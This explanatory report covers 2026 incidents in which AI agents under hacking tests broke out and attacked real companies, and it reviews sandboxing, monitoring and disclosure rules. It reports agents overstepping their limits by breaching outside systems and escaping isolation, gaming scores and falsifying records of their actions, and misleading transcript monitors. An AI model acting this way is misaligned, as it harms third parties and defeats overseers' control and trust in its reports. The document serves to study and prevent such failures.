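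The instructions were also incomplete. None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems were in scope. Irregular's instructions gave addresses for the simulated target but did not explicitly prohibit a model from looking elsewhere if it couldn't reach the target there. AISI's prompt was clearer about targets and named several systems as out of bounds, but it did not specify what the agents could use the internet for.

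Tasks without a solution made the problem worse. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Some of them were impossible, because the flaw that the model was told to use could not produce a working attack. The agents rarely gave up. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating but carried on because they expected the scoring system to check their method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

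In other incidents, too, the model had run into difficulty with its task. In the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company. The early Opus 4.6 model broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the behavior.

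### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this view, the people who left the connection open were mainly at fault, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and treated what they found as part of it. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its security and the models' behaviour. By September it considered the behaviour misaligned and said it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

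Anthropic changed its view after experiments that restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests that the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

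Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified the company as real but treated attacking it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented that incident, but it is less certain that one would have stopped Mythos 5.

AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. Because the recreations were simulations, a model that treated them as simulations was partly right, so its behaviour there is an uncertain guide to what it would do on a real network.

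The evidence of misalignment is clearest at OpenAI, where agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions and continued anyway. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because it might help the group cheat. Some also worked on ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the researchers saw, the purpose was to fool the automated scoring system rather than people. OpenAI reported that a few agents refused to take part.

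The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose which period the researchers studied and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the main model involved, and they relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to investigate the company's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only the company's internal risk report, so it does not replace that investigation.

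Operational failure and misalignment both help explain these incidents. At Irregular, a sealed network would have prevented the harm whatever the models were inclined to do. Even on an open network, a model that stopped at the first good evidence of a real target would have done little damage. The operational explanation is weaker at OpenAI because the models defeated the company's isolation measures, although staff had several chances to stop them. AISI (2026) treats alignment failures as a contributing cause but holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

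### Are the disclosures advertising?

A company that reports a break-in by its own model is also telling customers how capable the model is. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity in this way in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. OpenAI's 2026 technical report is open to the same charge, because it calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and stresses that the agents overcame hardened defences. Irregular, by contrast, said that its incident revealed nothing notable about any model's abilities, because the target would have been easy for most leading models to attack.

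The charge is not a good reason to doubt that the incidents happened. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI did, and AISI has no model to sell. The disclosures also hurt OpenAI, which admitted that it had missed warnings and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Readers have more reason to be wary of how companies interpret their own incidents. In July Anthropic emphasised that its newest model had stopped its attack once it identified its target as real, and called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better. When Anthropic later restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

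### Did any model try to spread?

None of these cases amounted to the self-proliferation that Shevlane and colleagues feared, in which a model escapes and pays for its own spread. Anthropic found that none of its models in the first three incidents had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. Mythos 5 looked for money, but only to pay for something its task required. AISI's agents did not try to break out of their sandbox.

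OpenAI's agents came closest. They escaped, took control of other people's computers and kept their access for days. OpenAI described them gathering credentials and sharing discoveries, but not copying themselves or paying for their own computing power. When OpenAI repaired the service that held the message board, agents built a new board within days. On 19 July, a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access.

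## How can dangerous capabilities be tested safely, and what does safety cost the test?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI each published changes to how they run hacking tests. One of the tests that went wrong at Irregular shows what the changes are meant to prevent. It was meant to measure whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company's main database. The model had to explore the company's systems, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. In a handful of runs, models left the simulated company and attacked a real one with the same name.

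### Designing and sealing the test

A test task must have a solution, and Anthropic now tells its partners to confirm this before each run because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. This is hardest to confirm for the most important tests, since a task that would reveal a new ability may be one that nobody has solved. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely by rewarding them when they do.

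The prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open by mistake, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

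Irregular had checked its fictional company's name but missed a little-known website. It now wants to repeat the check before every run, because people constantly register new web addresses. Internet standards reserve a few address endings, such as .test, that nobody can register. No real company could have such an address, but the model could more easily detect that it was in an exercise.

Anthropic's partners must run hacking tests without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and partners must verify this before every evaluation because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about whether the network was isolated. The model under test should also look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. During this test, the tester supervises closely, cuts off the internet, ideally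 adds a second sandbox around the first, and instructs the model to stop and report if it gets out. The test is itself a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a record of a successful escape needs as much protection as a record of any other attack method.

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that did. OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly. It is putting one layer of network controls around each sandbox and an independent layer around the whole cluster, so that a single failure does not open a way out. Simple configuration errors also need attention. When Anthropic reviewed its recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken through its sandboxing tools, but it found faulty configurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

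### Watching a test that looks like an attack

Anthropic also requires partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test. Irregular found that existing security tools helped little, because they flag most of the attacks the model is allowed to make. Its staff usually have 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so they cannot read everything.

The rarity of real incidents makes the problem worse. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary runs (both rates are invented). If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, which is more frequent than Irregular reported, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms and probably one real one in that many runs. Staff may then dismiss the real alarm along with the others. This has happened with Anthropic's training environments, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings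 as false positives and flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

Monitors work better when they are given the scope of the exercise. They then only have to judge whether an action targets an outside system, which is easier than judging whether it is malicious. In a sealed test, almost any attempt to reach an outside address is suspicious. If the test allows internet access, the monitor has to distinguish between downloading a tool from a website and attacking the website.

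A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new transcript-review software on its own incidents, the software missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly and mistakenly written that its environment was simulated, and the software treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Network records are a useful check on such monitoring because they show where a connection went even when the model's reasoning is wrong about it.

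### Stopping the test and telling those affected

When Anthropic's monitor detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI still relies more on staff, whom it aims to notify within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

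Those two steps could take an hour, about as long as Mythos 5's malicious software was online, so people who follow the rule may still be too slow to prevent harm. OpenAI is working on automatic shutdown for when nobody responds. In July, it resumed testing before its response leaders understood what the agents had been doing, and it is now also setting clearer rules for who can approve a restart.

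The people affected need to be told quickly so they can replace stolen credentials. Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying its first incidents, though at first it could reach only two of the three. AISI worked with GitHub, the software-sharing site its agents had used, to remove what the agents had left there and inform the users they had contacted. AISI told OpenAI about its model's part in the incident on 3 August, six days after stopping the test.

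### Internet access

A test sealed off from the internet may make a model look weaker than it is. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. Without it, a test may miss a danger before the model is released. AISI had allowed access for much the same reason.

AISI now requires a positive case for internet access instead of granting it by default. It is also building into its cyber ranges the finer controls that its other evaluations already had. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October.

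Testers can provide some of what the internet offers without a live connection by installing tools in advance or supplying stored copies of web pages. OpenAI allows its high-risk tests to use only a service that supplies stored copies, and only where the work needs it. But every added service could also give the model a way out of the test environment, as OpenAI found.

If a model carries out a dangerous attack on a sealed network, the tester knows that it is dangerous, but a model that fails might still have succeeded with the tools and information available online. Testers could therefore run the sealed version first and allow internet access only if a stronger performance would change the decision about release. As a further condition for tests of its unreleased models, Anthropic will work out with the partner whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes outside its scope.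 Irregular's experience suggests that this ability will be hard to demonstrate.

### Harmless stand-ins

To find out whether AI helps people make a dangerous virus, testers can give volunteers safer tasks that need similar skills, because asking them to make the virus itself would be irresponsible. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the process of producing a virus from its genetic material.

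| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Only four or five people in each group completed the workflow, so that comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis pooled the results and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the success).

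The trial measured practical work, which a written test cannot measure. But completing such tasks does not show that someone could produce a dangerous pathogen, and people who fail might succeed with more time or training. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

When a test involves computers, the tester can simulate the systems as well as the target. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating had earned rewards, then tested it in scenarios where another language model generated the computers' responses. The model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The original version and several public models misbehaved less. The tests put no real system at risk, but this kind of simulation suits alignment evaluations better than capability evaluations, because the model simulating the computers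 determines whether an attack works.

### Outside testers

Independent testing requires a developer to share something valuable, and possibly dangerous, with another organisation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the security risks of this sharing in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence research institute. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

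The researchers identified seven risks. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or bypass its safeguards. A tester could accidentally expose sensitive information, an attacker could obtain a tester's login details, or access could continue after the agreed period. The framework treats use of the model as a weapon as a possible outcome of any of these risks. They rated the risks as low, medium or high for each type of access and suggested controls.

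| What the tester can do | Risks rated high | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read answers | Bypassing safeguards | Time-limited access; agreed rules for disclosure |
| Read the model's internal parts | Theft; accidental exposure | Secure environments that prevent copying |
| Change the model's internal parts | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use as a weapon; lasting access | Sandboxed fine-tuning; vetting; automatic expiry of credentials |
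| Use the computing infrastructure | Stolen login details; lasting access | Hardware security keys; regular checks on access |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Restricting access would reduce many of the risks but make evaluations less informative, because a tester who can only ask the model questions sees what it does but has little evidence about why.

The framework mainly covers harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, rather than a model's own misbehaviour, so it would not have prevented the 2026 incidents by itself. Even a tester with the most limited access to a model can connect it to a badly sealed network. Anthropic's requirements of 31 August address this gap. They apply to every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and the company follows them in its own tests.

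Strict rules for outside testers protect the public only if outside tests take place, and the developer still decides who may test an unreleased model. Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI.

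### After a model proves dangerous

By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of models behind most of the Hugging Face attack and locked down their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. It moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version, which shows why a developer needs a complete record of its copies before an emergency.

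Deleting the weights would have removed the risk of theft, but it would have left investigators with only the model's transcripts. They may need the model itself, as Anthropic did for its experiments on its own incidents.

Transcripts need protection as well, because they can contain attack methods, stolen credentials and victims' data. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident for others to study, but initially withheld the remaining transcripts to protect the affected organisations. Irregular recommends that developers and testers agree in advance on how to share such records. They also have to agree on how long to keep them. Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require testers to destroy data. Doing so protects the developer's secrets but could also destroy evidence. Anthropic discovered its January incident only because the records still existed.

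Independent reviewers can check whether a company has interpreted its records fairly. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, employees may share confidential information, and METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI also plans to have METR review its case. METR is now the main reviewer for three organisations, while its regular work of testing models depends on access from developers. More reviewers would reduce reliance on one group's judgement.

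### Which rules are binding?

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Its signatories promise independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues note that the code does not define appropriate access. The code also sets a five-day deadline for first reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. These duties fall on the developer, so an outside tester takes them on mainly through its contract.

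American federal policy relies on voluntary measures. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In October the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on containing tests. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for such tests.

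NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices, including technical controls, monitoring, preserving evidence, verifying containment before a restart, and notifying affected parties and the government. It defines an incident broadly enough to include significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach the operator's limits, even implicit ones. If an agent exceeded the intended scope of a test, the tester would therefore have an incident to report even if they had forgotten to state that scope.

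State law is binding but narrower. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-ins during Irregular's tests of Claude injured nobody, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, so they would probably fall outside the law. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents and takes effect in January 2027.

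AISI's new rules apply to its own tests, and its sandboxing guidelines are advice to others. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. As of May 2026, Hurel and colleagues knew of no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to leading models. Irregular has since promised a white paper on best practices, and OpenAI has said it will take part.

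Voluntary rules give the least protection to people outside the industry. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticised the American guidance for leaving victims exposed. The guidance recommends that testers coordinate with affected parties, but it gives companies no right to be told when a model has entered their systems.
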